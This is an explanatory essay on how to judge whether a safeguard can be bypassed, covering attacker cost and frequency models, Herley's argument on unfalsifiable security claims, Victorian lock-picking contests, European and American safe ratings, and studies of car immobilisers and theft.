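# Judging whether a safeguard can be bypassed: attacker cost, skill and frequency

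## What the statement "it can be bypassed" leaves out

A safeguard is any physical, digital or legal measure meant to reduce harm from people who act against it. Door locks, bank cards, age checks on websites and the filters on AI models are all safeguards. A bypass is any way to get what a safeguard is meant to deny, whether by breaking the safeguard or going around it. Almost every safeguard can be bypassed by somebody, so an engineer, insurer or regulator choosing between safeguards also needs to know who the attacker is, how much money, time and skill the bypass takes, how often such attackers try, and whether the safeguard works by stopping attempts or by discouraging them.

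Saying that a cipher key can be guessed doesn't help anyone choose between a short key and a long one, because it is true of both. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret number, the key, and anyone who guesses the key can read the message. Engineers measure the length of a key in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, has 56-bit keys. Its successor has keys of 128 bits or more. According to NIST's *Commerce Secretary Announces New Standard for Global Information Security*, an announcement by the US standards agency, there are about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ keys of the shorter length and 3.4 × 10³⁸ of the longer. A machine that tries a trillion keys a second would get through all the 56-bit keys in about 20 hours. All the 128-bit keys would take it about 10¹⁹ years, hundreds of millions of times the age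 of the universe.

Even for the shorter key, the answer depends on who is guessing. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) estimated what attackers with different resources could do with the hardware on sale in late 1995. The table gives some of their estimates.

| Attacker | Budget | Average time to find a 40-bit key | Average time to find a 56-bit key |
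|---|---|---|---|
| Casual hacker, spare computer time | Tiny | 1 week | Infeasible |
| Casual hacker, one programmable chip | $400 | 5 hours | 38 years |
| Small business, programmable chips | $10,000 | 12 minutes | 556 days |
| Corporate department, custom chips | $300,000 | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| Big company, custom chips | $10 million | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Intelligence agency, custom chips | $300 million | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds |

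In 1995, a firm whose secrets lost their value within a month could reasonably have relied on DES to protect them from a small competitor, but not from a large one. The estimated times to break DES are upper limits because they assume that no attacker finds a shortcut, which Blaze and colleagues call a rash assumption.

### The terms of an estimate

Each row of the table is a small *threat model*, which states what a safeguard protects, from whom, and what those attackers can do. The *attacker budget* is the money, time, people and equipment an attacker has available for one attempt or campaign. *Skill level* is the training and experience an attacker needs, from layman to specialist. The table has no column for skill, although making a custom chip requires engineers that a casual hacker doesn't have.

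A threat model also lists the attacks that a safeguard does not address. Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley gives an example in the IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness* (2017). A user can pick a 20-character password and change it four times a day, but this doesn't help if a criminal has installed a program on the user's computer that records every keystroke. The password may still be excellent against guessing.

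*Attempt frequency* is the number of attempts a given class of attacker makes in a stated period. It matters because repeated attempts can make an unlikely success likely. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. When q is one in 10,000, a single attempt a year is a negligible threat, but 10,000 attempts a year have a 63% chance of at least one success.

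Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, applies this formula to computer systems with several layers of defence to see what happens if AI multiplies the number of attacks. An attempt has to get through all n layers, each of which fails with probability p, so q = pⁿ. Ten weak layers that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of any breach down to one in 1,000 against only about five attempts. By the same formula, twenty-five such layers do so against about 1.5 million attempts.

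That reassuring result depends on independence, and real attackers can be less or more dangerous than it implies. Copies of one computer worm all try the same trick, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and a million copies are little more dangerous than one. An attacker who learns from failure is far more dangerous than the formula implies. Lohn also models an attacker for whom a layer, once broken, stays broken. Such an attacker needs on average n(1 − p)/p failed attempts to get through all n layers, which is about 33 for the same twenty-five layers. An attacker who started afresh each time would need about 1.5 billion attempts on average. The defender has to catch the attacker who learns during those 33 failures, so the chance of detection at each attempt becomes as important as the strength of the layers.

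*Discovery cost* is what it takes to find a bypass for the first time, and *repeat cost* is what it takes to use one that someone has already found. The two can differ greatly. In *Closing the Door on Net-NTLMv1*, Losby (2026) announced that the security firm Mandiant had published precomputed tables for an old Windows login protocol that relies on DES. Mandiant did most of the work when it made the tables with Google's computing resources, and nobody has to repeat it. Anyone who downloads the tables can recover a key for that protocol in under 12 hours, on hardware that costs less than $600.

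Thieves can spread a discovery cost in the same way. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, calculated what an unknown software flaw is worth to a thief who uses it to rob one victim after another. The expected profit from each theft is the chance of success times the loot, minus the chance of conviction times the fine. Each theft also carries some probability, d, that defenders will notice the method and repair the flaw everywhere. The thief can therefore expect 1/d thefts before the method stops working, so the flaw is worth the expected profit per theft divided by d. In an invented example, if the expected profit is $800 per theft and d is 2%, the thief can expect fifty thefts and $40,000, and would rationally pay up to that sum to find the flaw. If defenders double d to 4%, the flaw is worth $20,000.

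On this model, a thief weighs the cost of finding a flaw in a piece of software against the total loot from all the companies that run it. A company that runs the same software as others therefore can't conclude that it is safe just because breaking into its systems would cost more than their contents are worth.

### Two formulas and an example

A safeguard reduces harm by *prevention* when it makes attempts fail, and by *deterrence* when would-be attackers decide not to try. A simple formula keeps the two apart:

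Expected loss = would-be attackers × share who try × share of those who succeed × loss per success

Prevention lowers the third term and deterrence the second. Whether somebody tries is a separate question. For an attacker who is after money, the usual economic answer is a comparison. The attacker tries if:

chance of success × gain > cost + chance of being caught × penalty

Suppose 1,000 would-be attackers a year could each cause a $2,000 loss. Without a safeguard, they all try and succeed, and the annual loss is $2 million. With a safeguard, 900 never try, 80 try and fail, and 20 get past it. The annual loss falls to 20 × $2,000, or $40,000. The safeguard can be bypassed, but it still prevents 98% of the loss.

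Of the $1.96 million that the owner saves, $1.8 million comes from the 900 who stayed away and $160,000 from the 80 who failed. By this count, deterrence accounts for 92% of the savings and prevention for 8%. The count correctly records what happened to each attacker, but deterrence itself depends partly on the engineering, since people stay away partly because they expect to fail. As Schechter and Smith point out, tools that thwart attacks are also a deterrent.

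The second formula shows how. Suppose a success is worth $1,000 to the attacker, who has to sell the goods at half their value. An attempt costs $50 and carries a 5% chance of a penalty that the attacker values at $2,000. The right-hand side comes to $150, so an attempt isn't worthwhile for anyone with less than a 15% chance of success. The 100 who try have a 20% success rate, which is above that threshold. The other 900 may be less skilled, with a chance of perhaps 5%. If they stopped fearing the penalty and tried, 45 of them would succeed and the yearly loss would rise to $130,000. If they were as skilled as the first 100, it would rise to $400,000. An owner who sees only the 100 attempts cannot tell which of these losses to expect if the other 900 tried.

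If somebody publishes a tool that carries out the bypass, the repeat cost drops to $10 and the chance of success rises to 80% for everybody. An attempt is then worth $800 and costs $110, so all 1,000 try and 800 succeed. The loss rises to $1.6 million, forty times what it was, even though the statement "it can be bypassed" was just as true before the tool came out.

The owner's accounts also don't show *displacement*, in which an attacker moves to another target, method or place when a safeguard raises the cost of the first. If half of the 900 rob somebody else of $2,000 each, the owner's losses still fall by 98%, but everyone's losses together fall from $2 million to $940,000, or 53%. Car theft records provide some evidence of how much displacement actually occurs.

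Both formulas are crude. The first treats all attackers and all losses as alike, and critics object that people often invent the shares they put into it. The second fits only people who weigh money against risk, which is why Schechter and Smith limit their model to thieves and leave out terrorists. A teenager who wants to see a forbidden website, or a state that wants a rival's secrets, also weighs the gain against the effort and risk in some way, but an analyst will struggle to put that gain in dollars. Every attacker also acts on a belief about the chance of success, and that belief may be wrong, as when a dummy camera deters people who think it is real.

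### Herley's argument about claims that nothing can refute

The claim "it can be bypassed" persists despite having so little content, partly because no evidence counts against it. Herley (2016) gave the fullest account of why in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*.

A burglar who opens a safe shows that it was insecure, but if nobody opens it for twenty years, it may be secure or a capable burglar may not have come along yet. Calling something secure is a claim about an indefinite future, so no number of years without a break-in can prove it. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Those years don't prove that the password is secure, but they can't refute a critic who calls it insecure either, and neither could any longer period.

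Nobody can refute a claim that a security measure is necessary, however absurd the measure. Refuting "you must do X to be secure" would require showing that something is secure without X, and no observation can show that a thing is secure.

People who see the problem often weaken "will" to "can" and claim that if you do not do X, a bad outcome can occur. Herley considers this a tautology, because it means only that whatever X does not make impossible remains possible. "It can be bypassed" is the same kind of tautology when the speaker has no particular bypass in mind.

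People also often try to fix the statement by adding a condition, such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker". This condition is too vague to test, because if the attack fails or never happens, the speaker can always say that the attacker was not motivated enough.

Claiming only that X improves security does not help either. If people who do X and people who do not are harmed equally often, a defender of X still has several good replies. X may be like lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks. Attackers may be using an easier route for now. Or the attack may be so rare, say one user in a million each year, that a difference would show up only among millions of users over several years. Each reply may be true, but together they mean that finding no difference never counts against X.

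Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. For example, one might claim that among accounts that receive at least 1,000 password guesses a year, those with longer passwords will be taken over less often. If accounts with shorter passwords are taken over at the same rate, the claim has been shown to be false.

The 1996 table of key lengths contains testable claims of this kind. It estimated that $300,000 of custom chips could find a DES key in three hours. Two years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built such a machine. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* gives its cost as about $130,000 and its average time per key as 4.5 days. Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length* puts the cost at under $250,000 and reports that the machine found one key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possibilities.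 Allowing for the smaller budget, the attack was some fifteen to thirty times slower than the 1996 estimate. That is a large error for leading experts to make on an unusually well-defined problem, but readers can find and measure it. The estimate was still good enough to show that DES would not hold against a company with money to spend.

Herley's argument does not apply to a bypass that someone has demonstrated. A demonstration refutes any claim that the safeguard is sufficient, and security claims are ordinarily corrected this way. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) goes further and proposes that such claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. But a demonstration cannot establish that the safeguard is worthless or that everyone needs a stronger one, because those conclusions require the missing facts about cost, skill and frequency.

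Herley's practical concern is that security measures accumulate, because people can cite any new attack, real or imagined, to justify adding one, but no observation can justify removing one. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) applies the point to organisations, where old controls pile up because nobody can disprove the warning that dropping one has made the system less secure. A user who follows the resulting advice to have a different strong password for each of 100 accounts must memorise 4,525 random bits, which Herley compares to memorising the first 1,362 places of π.

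Comparing outcomes works for passwords, because there are billions of them and criminals attack them daily, but it will not work for thefts so rare that no country has a useful count. For such thefts, an assessor can still test narrower claims, such as how long a trained team takes to get through a door.

### Whether cheap attacks make "can" mean "will"

Herley cites a serious argument for the opposite view. According to a standard textbook, readers should expect an intruder to use any available means of penetration. The usual justification is that computer attacks, unlike burglaries, cost almost nothing. If the cost and the chance of being caught both fall to zero in the second formula, any chance of gain is enough to justify an attack, so every would-be attacker will try everything and every possible attack will happen.

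Herley cites Odlyzko's *Providing Security With Insecure Systems* (2010) for the premise about cost. Odlyzko does hold that actions online are cheaper, faster and more widespread than actions in the physical world, but his conclusion is nearly the reverse of the textbook's. He asks why the long-predicted computer disasters had not happened, and notes that many weaknesses had long been known in principle without anyone exploiting them. Attackers have limited resources, make mistakes, and need accomplices to launder the money.

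Herley replies, in part, that moving from "will" to "can" does not make security any easier to observe, because nobody can observe that an outcome is impossible. A mathematical proof can rule out an attack, but only under assumptions about what the attacker can do. If an assumption overstates the attacker's powers, no later event will reveal the error.

Herley makes the other, economic part of the argument at length in a separate article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. With two billion people online and even two million attackers, a third of the number of software developers at the time, users outnumber attackers by 1,000 to one. They cannot all be facing someone who will keep trying until something works. He then gives three arguments against treating the cost of an attack as zero. First, if any attack were free, criminals would run it continuously against everybody, and spam would drown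 out all other traffic. Second, a script that finds dozens of victims today needs new victims tomorrow, along with equipment that somebody has to set up and pay for. Third, stolen passwords do not by themselves give a thief the money, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers. The thief needs people who will pass the money on in a form that no bank can reverse, and such people are scarce. Stolen bank logins sold for a tiny fraction of the balances behind them.

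The average gain over all attempts, including the failures, must therefore exceed the cost. Florêncio and Herley give an example in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Knowing the name of someone's dog will occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts it would open are worth.

The textbook view is close to the truth for attacks such as mass phishing emails, which cost hardly more for two million targets than for one million. Herley rightly accepts that everyone needs a defence against these. His reply holds for attacks that take effort for each victim, where the attacker has to know whom to pick. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one success in 20 to break even, the attacker must find a visible trait 500 times as common among the profitable targets as among the rest, which few attackers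 can do.

The weak point is that effort per victim can fall. Herley's figures for criminal income date from around 2010, and he treats ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, as one modest prospect among several. Ransomware has since become a large criminal business because it lets thieves collect directly from the victim. AI could similarly reduce the work of choosing and deceiving individual targets, and Lohn starts from the expectation that it will make varied attacks cheap at scale. An attack that was too expensive to worry about one year may be routine a few years later, with no change in the safeguard. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) states that, as a general rule, all security claims have a lifetime. In late 1995, an attacker with $10,000 needed a year and a half to find a DES key. Thirty years later, an attacker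 could find one overnight for $600, though only for the one protocol that Mandiant's tables cover.

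## Safes and locks: ratings in minutes, tools and noise

London lockmakers once advertised their products by daring people to open them. Joseph Bramah's firm displayed a padlock in its Piccadilly shop window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could make a tool that picked it. Its rival Chubb sold a "detector" lock, which jammed if a lock-picker raised one of its levers too far, so the owner would learn of the attempt. By 1851 both locks had long been reputed to be unpickable, as the historian Churchill recounts in *The spectacle of security* (2015).

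Alfred Hobbs, an American locksmith, came to London that year to represent the New York lockmakers Day & Newell at the Great Exhibition, and promoted their lock by opening competitors' locks. On 22 July, in front of witnesses, he picked a Chubb lock on the iron door of a strongroom in Westminster in 25 minutes, then relocked it with his instruments in seven. The witnesses' certificate, reprinted in *National Insecurity* (Kastner, 2006), also states that Hobbs had examined only the keyhole and had never had access to the keys. Two days later he started on the Bramah padlock, which sat in a room at Bramah's shop in a wooden casing that exposed only the keyhole. Hobbs had up to thirty days alone with it, and opened it after 51 hours of work over 16 days.

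A Bramah key pushes a set of small metal slides into the lock, each to its own depth. Eighteen slides allow more than 470 million permutations, so someone who tried one a second would need about 15 years to try them all. Hobbs kept steady pressure on the bolt and worked on one slide at a time, feeling how it resisted and moving it until it no longer blocked the bolt. His work therefore grew with the number of slides rather than the number of combinations, much as it does for the attacker in Lohn's model who never has to break the same layer twice.

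In Manchester in 1854, Hobbs failed to pick a lock by Edwin Cotterill within the agreed 24 hours. He used a hoop with twelve wires that each moved one slider. He rested the end of the wire against one of his teeth, which he thought would feel the vibration better than his fingers.

### What the contests proved

Bankers wrote panicked letters to the newspapers after Hobbs picked the Bramah lock. Bramah & Co. objected that he had enjoyed exclusive access to the lock and had kept an instrument in the keyhole throughout, conditions no burglar would get. The Exhibition's jury on locks declined to say which locks were more secure. Chubb announced improvements, but in 1890 the firm was still disputing accounts of its defeat. Inventors patented defences against Hobbs's method, such as false notches to mislead the picker and revolving guards to keep a second tool out of the keyhole.

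According to Linda Hall Library's *Alfred Charles Hobbs* (2021), neither firm's sales suffered, and a lock that resists picking for 51 hours is still fairly impregnable. Churchill found in Chubb's accounts that its sales roughly doubled between 1850–51 and 1860–61. A good economy helped, but he thinks the contests also persuaded people to replace old locks.

Surviving a contest proved even less about a lock than failing one. Eight years after Hobbs's attempt, Cotterill was still insisting that it was too late to dispute the security of his locks. Hobbs had already replied, rightly, that makers had to keep testing their products against the burglars of the day. An English locksmith named Garbutt tried for thirty days in 1851 to open the lock made by Hobbs's own employers and failed, but the American locksmith Linus Yale picked it soon afterwards.

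Churchill considers the lock-picking contests poor judges of quality, partly because the losers could nearly always dispute the result. Some attempts took place in private, and some without an agreement about which lock to use. In 1854 Chubb's foreman, John Goater, publicly picked a Hobbs lock, and much of the press celebrated it as a British victory. The lock was a cheap model for drawers and tills, and Hobbs said he had already pointed out its flaw.

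The contests were also artificial. A burglar would not have 16 days to pick a lock, and the contests did not test other ways of getting past one. One journalist remarked that housebreakers could open a Chubb or a Hobbs with a jemmy, a short crowbar, as easily as the most ordinary lock. The safe-maker George Price asked around in the 1850s and found no case of a thief picking a good modern lock. A decade later he examined 36 recent safe-breakings and found two by lock-picking. Price had a commercial interest because he sold safes, but the famous robberies of the period fit his count. For example, the thieves who took gold from the South-Eastern Railway in 1855 opened Chubb locks with copies of the original keys.

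In 1865 a gang broke into a jeweller's shop in Cornhill, in the City of London. They ignored the lock on the safe, hammered metal wedges into the frame and wrenched the door open. Hobbs had measured with some care how hard it was to get into a strongroom by picking the lock, but burglars were using easier methods. Churchill argues that lock-picking contests were partly to blame, because they had led manufacturers to focus on locks and neglect the safes around them. By 1870 the contests had virtually disappeared.

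### How the European standard grades a safe

The European standard for safes, EN 1143-1, requires testers to choose the tools and plan of attack that they think will give the safe its lowest score. The figures below come from Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014), which reproduces the 2012 edition in full. The current edition, CEN's *Secure storage units* (2019), follows the same structure.

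The manufacturer gives the laboratory a safe and drawings showing its cross-sections, the layout of its locks and bolts, and the position of any specially hardened areas. A team leader studies both, directs the operatives who cut and drill, and has a timekeeper record every step. The team can make exploratory attacks first to find the weak points. The drawings and exploratory attacks give the testers the knowledge a burglar with inside information would have, so a good score does not depend on keeping the design secret.

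The attack ends in either *partial access* or *complete access*. Partial access requires a hole that a rigid block 125 mm across can pass through, which is about big enough for an arm. For complete access, the team must make a hole for a block 350 mm across, remove the door, or open it at least 300 mm wide. The standard also permits square and rectangular blocks of similar size. Partial access is enough to steal a bag of diamonds, but stealing boxes of banknotes may require the larger opening.

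The timekeeper starts the clock when a tool touches the safe and stops it when the tool comes away. Time spent freeing a stuck drill counts, but time spent clearing debris, inspecting the damage or waiting for smoke to disperse does not. Counting only contact time makes results easier to compare, because a team that stops for a rest or a discussion gets the same score as one that works straight through. It also means that the whole attack takes longer than the recorded time.

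The team then calculates the resistance value, V, in resistance units:

V = (total tool time in minutes × highest tool coefficient) + sum of basic values

The *tool coefficient*, in units per minute, reflects the noise, smoke, fumes and other effects that make somebody more likely to notice the attack. It runs from 5 for small hand tools to 35 for the heaviest equipment, which testers may use only on strongrooms and their doors. The *basic value*, a fixed number of units for each tool, reflects how hard the tool is to obtain, get to the site and use, including the knowledge and experience needed.

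Suppose a team with a 1,350-watt hammer drill gains complete access after 12 minutes of tool contact. Annex A of the standard gives such a drill a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 25, so the attack scores 12 × 10 + 25, or 145 units. The team could also get in with small saws and hand drills, which have a coefficient of 5 and a basic value of zero, but this would take 40 minutes and score 200. The lower score decides the grade, so the safe gets 145. This example leaves out the small basic values of drill bits and saw blades.

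The score multiplies every minute by the highest coefficient, even minutes spent with quieter tools. If the team worked for ten minutes by hand and eight with the drill, the score would be 18 × 10 + 25, or 205. A loud tool therefore lowers the score only if it saves a lot of time.

The table shows the minimum scores for selected grades. The last column converts the score for complete access into minutes of contact with the same hammer drill.

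| Grade | Units, partial access | Units, complete access | Minutes with the hammer drill, complete access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 0.5 |
| I | 30 | 50 | 2.5 |
| II | 50 | 80 | 5.5 |
| III | 80 | 120 | 9.5 |
| IV | 120 | 180 | 15.5 |
| V | 180 | 270 | 24.5 |
| VI | 270 | 400 | 37.5 |
| X | 900 | 1,350 | 132.5 |
| XIII (strongrooms only) | none set | 4,500 | 447.5 |

The safe in the example earns grade III. The last column is only notional for the highest grades, because testers would choose heavier equipment. With tools that have a coefficient of 35, a grade XIII strongroom has to withstand at most 129 minutes of contact, and less once the basic values are counted.

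A safe of grade 0, the lowest grade, can give way to a hammer drill after 30 seconds and still meet its grade, because 25 of its 30 units represent the difficulty of getting and handling the drill. A builder who already owns a drill and knows how to use it avoids most of that difficulty. The same safe would have to withstand small hand tools for six minutes. The number of minutes a grade represents therefore depends on the tools used, so a buyer who wants a figure in minutes has to specify which tools the burglar will bring.

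The score combines the attacker's equipment, skill, time and risk of being noticed into a single number, which makes safes easy to compare but hides how much each factor contributes. The risk of being noticed depends on the building. A burglar working below occupied flats may not dare to use a hammer drill, but in an isolated warehouse the noise is little deterrent, and the coefficient overstates the protection.

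### Why a real burglary takes a different time

The introduction to the standard states that real burglaries are likely to take considerably longer than the test, depending on the criminal, the place and the tools available. *Secure storage units* (2019), a page on the current edition from BSI, the British standards body, makes the same point. Burglars seldom have drawings of the safe or an identical one to practise on. They work in unfamiliar rooms, stop to listen, and have to carry their equipment in.

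Other test rules, however, can make the test slower than a real burglary, because they impose limits that burglars don't face. No more than two people may work on the safe at once, and they may not run two electric power tools at the same time. They may strike no more than 250 blows with a two-handed hammer in one attack. The standard gives no figure for how far real times differ from test times, so a grade is more reliable for ranking safes than for predicting how long a particular burglary will last.

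Burglars can also remove the safe and open it elsewhere, where noise hardly matters, so a free-standing safe that weighs less than 1,000 kg must have at least one anchoring hole. For grades up to III, the anchoring must withstand a pull of 50 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of five tonnes. From grade IV, it must withstand 100 kilonewtons.

A safe's grade alone does not show whether it resists explosives, because that test is separate and optional for manufacturers. For a grade IV safe, the laboratory detonates 70 grams of high explosive inside the closed safe and then attacks what is left with tools. The safe earns the extra mark "EX" if partial access still takes at least 9 units, compared with the 120 required for an undamaged safe of that grade.

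### American ratings in minutes

The main American standard for burglary-resistant safes, UL 687, uses minutes rather than resistance units. A safe rated TL-15 has to resist tools for 15 minutes, and one rated TL-30 for 30. As in Europe, only net working time counts. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* describes a team of two testers. According to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*, they succeed if they open the door or make a hole of six square inches (about 39 square centimetres) through the door or front face. That is about a third of the area that counts as partial access in Europe.

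The plain TL-15 and TL-30 ratings cover attacks on the door and front face only. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), which sets out the scope of UL 687, also lists classes ending in "X6" for safes that have passed an attack on the body as well. The 30-minute rating of an ordinary TL-30 safe does not cover a burglar who pulls it away from the wall and cuts through the back. Safes rated TRTL also resist cutting torches, and those rated TXTL resist torches and explosives.

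An American label is easier to read than a European grade and names the broad kinds of tools it covers. But it treats thirty minutes with a quiet tool the same as thirty with a loud one, so the buyer has to judge the risk of detection. Ratings can't be converted exactly between the two systems, because their tests use different tools, require holes of different sizes and attack different parts of the safe.

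Home gun safes are rated on a lower scale under another standard, UL 1037. UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* describes its three levels. At the lowest level, one technician attacks the safe for five minutes with common hand tools. At the middle level, two technicians attack for ten minutes with carbide drills and pressure devices, and may try to make a six-square-inch hole. The top-level test also lasts ten minutes but uses the most advanced tools, and any hole must be no larger than two square inches.

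### Insurance values and the need for an alarm

Insurers use the grades to decide how much a customer should keep in a safe. An annex in the Standards Malaysia edition lists UK insurance ratings for grades 0 to VI as 9.00 to 219.00 euros, evidently meaning thousands. The last column below divides each rating by the number of units the grade requires for complete access.

| Grade | Recommended value in the safe | Value per resistance unit |
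|---|---|---|
| 0 | €9,000 | €300 |
| I | €15,000 | €300 |
| II | €26,000 | €325 |
| III | €51,000 | €425 |
| IV | €88,000 | €490 |
| V | €146,000 | €540 |
| VI | €219,000 | €550 |

These are benchmarks, and the owner still has to agree a figure with the insurer. The annex says international banks and high-end jewellers generally need grade V. In the United States, American Security Safes says insurers may require a TL-rated safe for certain levels of cover.

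A better safe makes an attack harder and more likely to be caught, while a limit on the contents reduces what the attacker can gain. The recommended value of the contents rises faster than the resistance units, though one might expect them to rise in step if only resistance mattered. The largest jump in value per unit comes at grade III, which is also the first grade that requires a cable hole or some other provision for connecting the safe to an alarm. The annex does not explain the figures, but they would make sense if insurers expected safes with valuable contents to have alarms as well as thicker walls.

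No safe in this table would withstand an undisturbed burglar for a weekend. The grade IV safe, with its recommended €88,000, needs to withstand only 15.5 minutes of contact with the hammer drill. A safe delays a burglar, and it prevents the theft only if someone arrives before the delay runs out. The tool coefficient rests on the same assumption, since noise puts the burglar at risk only where someone may hear it and act.

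An alarm should go off when the attack begins, because one that goes off only when the door opens gives guards none of the delay that the owner paid for. If the alarm goes off when drilling starts and guards arrive ten minutes later, a grade IV safe will probably still be shut. If they take an hour, neither grade IV nor grade VI is likely to be enough against a competent team. Designers of heavily guarded sites calculate these times for the whole site, from the fence inwards.

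The grade also doesn't measure how often burglars try to break into safes. Insurers can learn something about this from their claims, but the laboratory can't learn it from testing a safe.

### Picking, skill and new tools

EN 1143-1 forbids testers to pick the lock or manipulate it open without damage, which was the one skill that the London contests tested. A separate standard, EN 1300, classifies locks by their resistance to unauthorised opening, and each grade of safe must have locks of a given class. A grade III safe needs one class B lock, grade IV needs two, and grade VI needs two class C locks. Testing safes and locks separately is reasonable given how rarely Price's burglars picked locks, but it leaves gaps when locks change. BSI's *NWIP for the Revision of EN 1143-1 Secure storage units*, a proposal for the next edition, notes that the safe standard does not yet include the newer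 standard for locks with a network connection.

According to the standard's text in Standards Malaysia, the results and the chance of repeating them also depend on the testing team's skill. An unskilled team takes longer, which gives the safe too high a score. The standard recommends that laboratories hold accreditation, run cooperative tests and share experience, and its drafters were developing machine-based tests in 2012. A second laboratory can still refute a grade by breaking into an identical safe for fewer units than the grade requires.

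Test methods can also stop matching what burglars do. CEN, the European standards committee, had a test that used core drills, which cut out a cylinder of material. CEN found from trial attacks on strongroom walls that this test did not represent how criminals worked, and it drafted new criteria in 2007.

Better tools are a larger problem, because they lower the resistance of safes that people have already bought. The 2019 edition added an optional test, called T2, with a more modern list of tools. Brookes, in *T2 certification*, an article for the manufacturer Chubbsafes, explains that the older list limited electric cutting discs to 800 watts, while the new one allows 1,350 watts and thinner, more abrasive discs. The new list also includes carbide-tipped hole cutters and circular saws sold in DIY shops. When laboratories tried the new tools on existing models, some high-grade safes lost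 up to two grades, so a grade V safe might offer only grade III protection. The UK insurance table lists €146,000 for grade V and €51,000 for grade III.

Chubbsafes sells T2-certified models and gains if customers worry about the older ones, but Brookes also says there is no evidence of burglars defeating currently certified safes. The finding concerns what a trained team can do with the tools, and burglars may take years to match that or may never try. Because T2 is optional, two new safes can both be grade V when only one has been tested against the newer tools, and buyers can identify that one by the "T2" after its grade.

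BSI's proposal reports that attacks with hydraulic tools have become more common and recommends preparing a test for them now, although they are not yet the main method. A draft of the new edition, DIN's *Secure storage units* (2026), appeared on 31 July 2026 and was open for public comment until 29 October.

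## Car immobilisers: measuring deterrence and prevention in theft figures

Car theft figures are better evidence of how often thieves try than tests of safes are, because police and insurers keep records on millions of nearly identical cars, some with a particular safeguard and some without it.

An engine immobiliser blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the key is in the ignition, so a thief can't start the engine by hot-wiring it. Determined thieves could always steal the key or take the car away on a truck, but for about ten years hardly any could defeat the device itself.

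### The European rule of 1998

The European Union made immobilisers compulsory in all new passenger cars from October 1998. The economists Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard used the rule to measure the device's effect on car theft in the Netherlands in *The Engine Immobilizer* (2013). The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), estimates that theft fell by 40%, after allowing for thieves who turned to cars without the device.

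A simple comparison of new cars with old ones would have been misleading, because theft risk changes as a car ages and manufacturers were also improving other security features. The rule helped because it applied to cars by build date, whatever their theft risk, and took effect quickly. The share of new Dutch cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% to 100% between 1994 and 1998. Manufacturers also made the device standard at different times, in 1995 for some models and as late as 1998 for others, so two cars of the same age in the same year could differ in whether they had one.

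Van Ours and Vollaard had records of every car stolen in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. They chose 24 models, from the Suzuki Alto to the Mercedes E-class, and divided the number stolen by the number on the road for each model, age and calendar year. This gave them 3,597 theft rates, to which they fitted an equation:

ln(theft rate) = β × share of cars with the device + year effect + age effect + model effect + year-of-manufacture effect + error

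The four effects account for differences in theft by calendar year, car age, model and year of manufacture. With those differences accounted for, β measures the immobiliser's effect on theft.

The working paper estimates β at −0.72 and reports this as a 72% lower risk of theft. A second version of the equation adds a term for older cars without the device, in the years when thieves could also find protected cars of the same model. The estimates are then a 26% rise in theft of those older cars and a 46% fall net of this displacement. But these percentages are read directly from the coefficients of a logarithmic equation, which is accurate only for small changes. The exact conversion, e^β − 1, gives a 51% lower risk for protected cars, a 30% rise for older ones and a net fall of 37%, which is close to the 40% in the published article. The displacement estimate is also imprecise, as the data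 are compatible with anything from almost no rise to one of about 70%.

The immobiliser reduced theft most for the cheapest cars. Theft fell by about half for city and economy cars and by a little under 30% for compact and mid-size ones. For executive cars the estimated fall is 15%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, although thieves stole new executive cars about four times as often as new city cars. Van Ours and Vollaard connect this pattern with what police investigators told them, which was that joyriders and people who want a lift home after a night out look for an easy car, while professionals steal to sell. The immobiliser was therefore a much stronger safeguard against these opportunists than against professionals.

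An immobiliser costs about €50. If a car has a 0.5% chance of theft each year and lasts 14.5 years, a 40% reduction averts 0.005 × 14.5 × 0.4, or 0.029 thefts per car. On the published figures, manufacturers have to spend €1,700 fitting 34 cars to avert one theft. Estimates of the social cost of a theft cited in the working paper range from €5,000 to €12,000, so the rule was worth its cost even though it covered many cars that nobody would have stolen.

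Van Ours and Vollaard found that the immobiliser stayed about equally effective for cars built up to ten years after it became standard. Thieves learned to defeat the electronics around the end of that period, but this took considerable preparation and technical knowledge. IEEE Spectrum's *Security Researchers Crack Popular Anti-Theft Protection for Cars* reports that a team of Dutch and British academics also broke a system used by Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo, in some cases within minutes.

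### Kia and Hyundai in the United States

The United States had no such rule. Most manufacturers fitted immobilisers anyway, but Hyundai and Kia were slow to follow. The device was standard on 26% of their 2015 models, compared with 96% of other makers', according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025). The institute collects claims data from American insurers.

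Before 2020, owners of these cars made theft claims about as often as other car owners. During the pandemic, people posted videos on social media that showed how to steal them. The cars had not changed, but thieves no longer had to work out a method or know somebody who had one. They could repeat the bypass with almost no skill or effort by copying a video.

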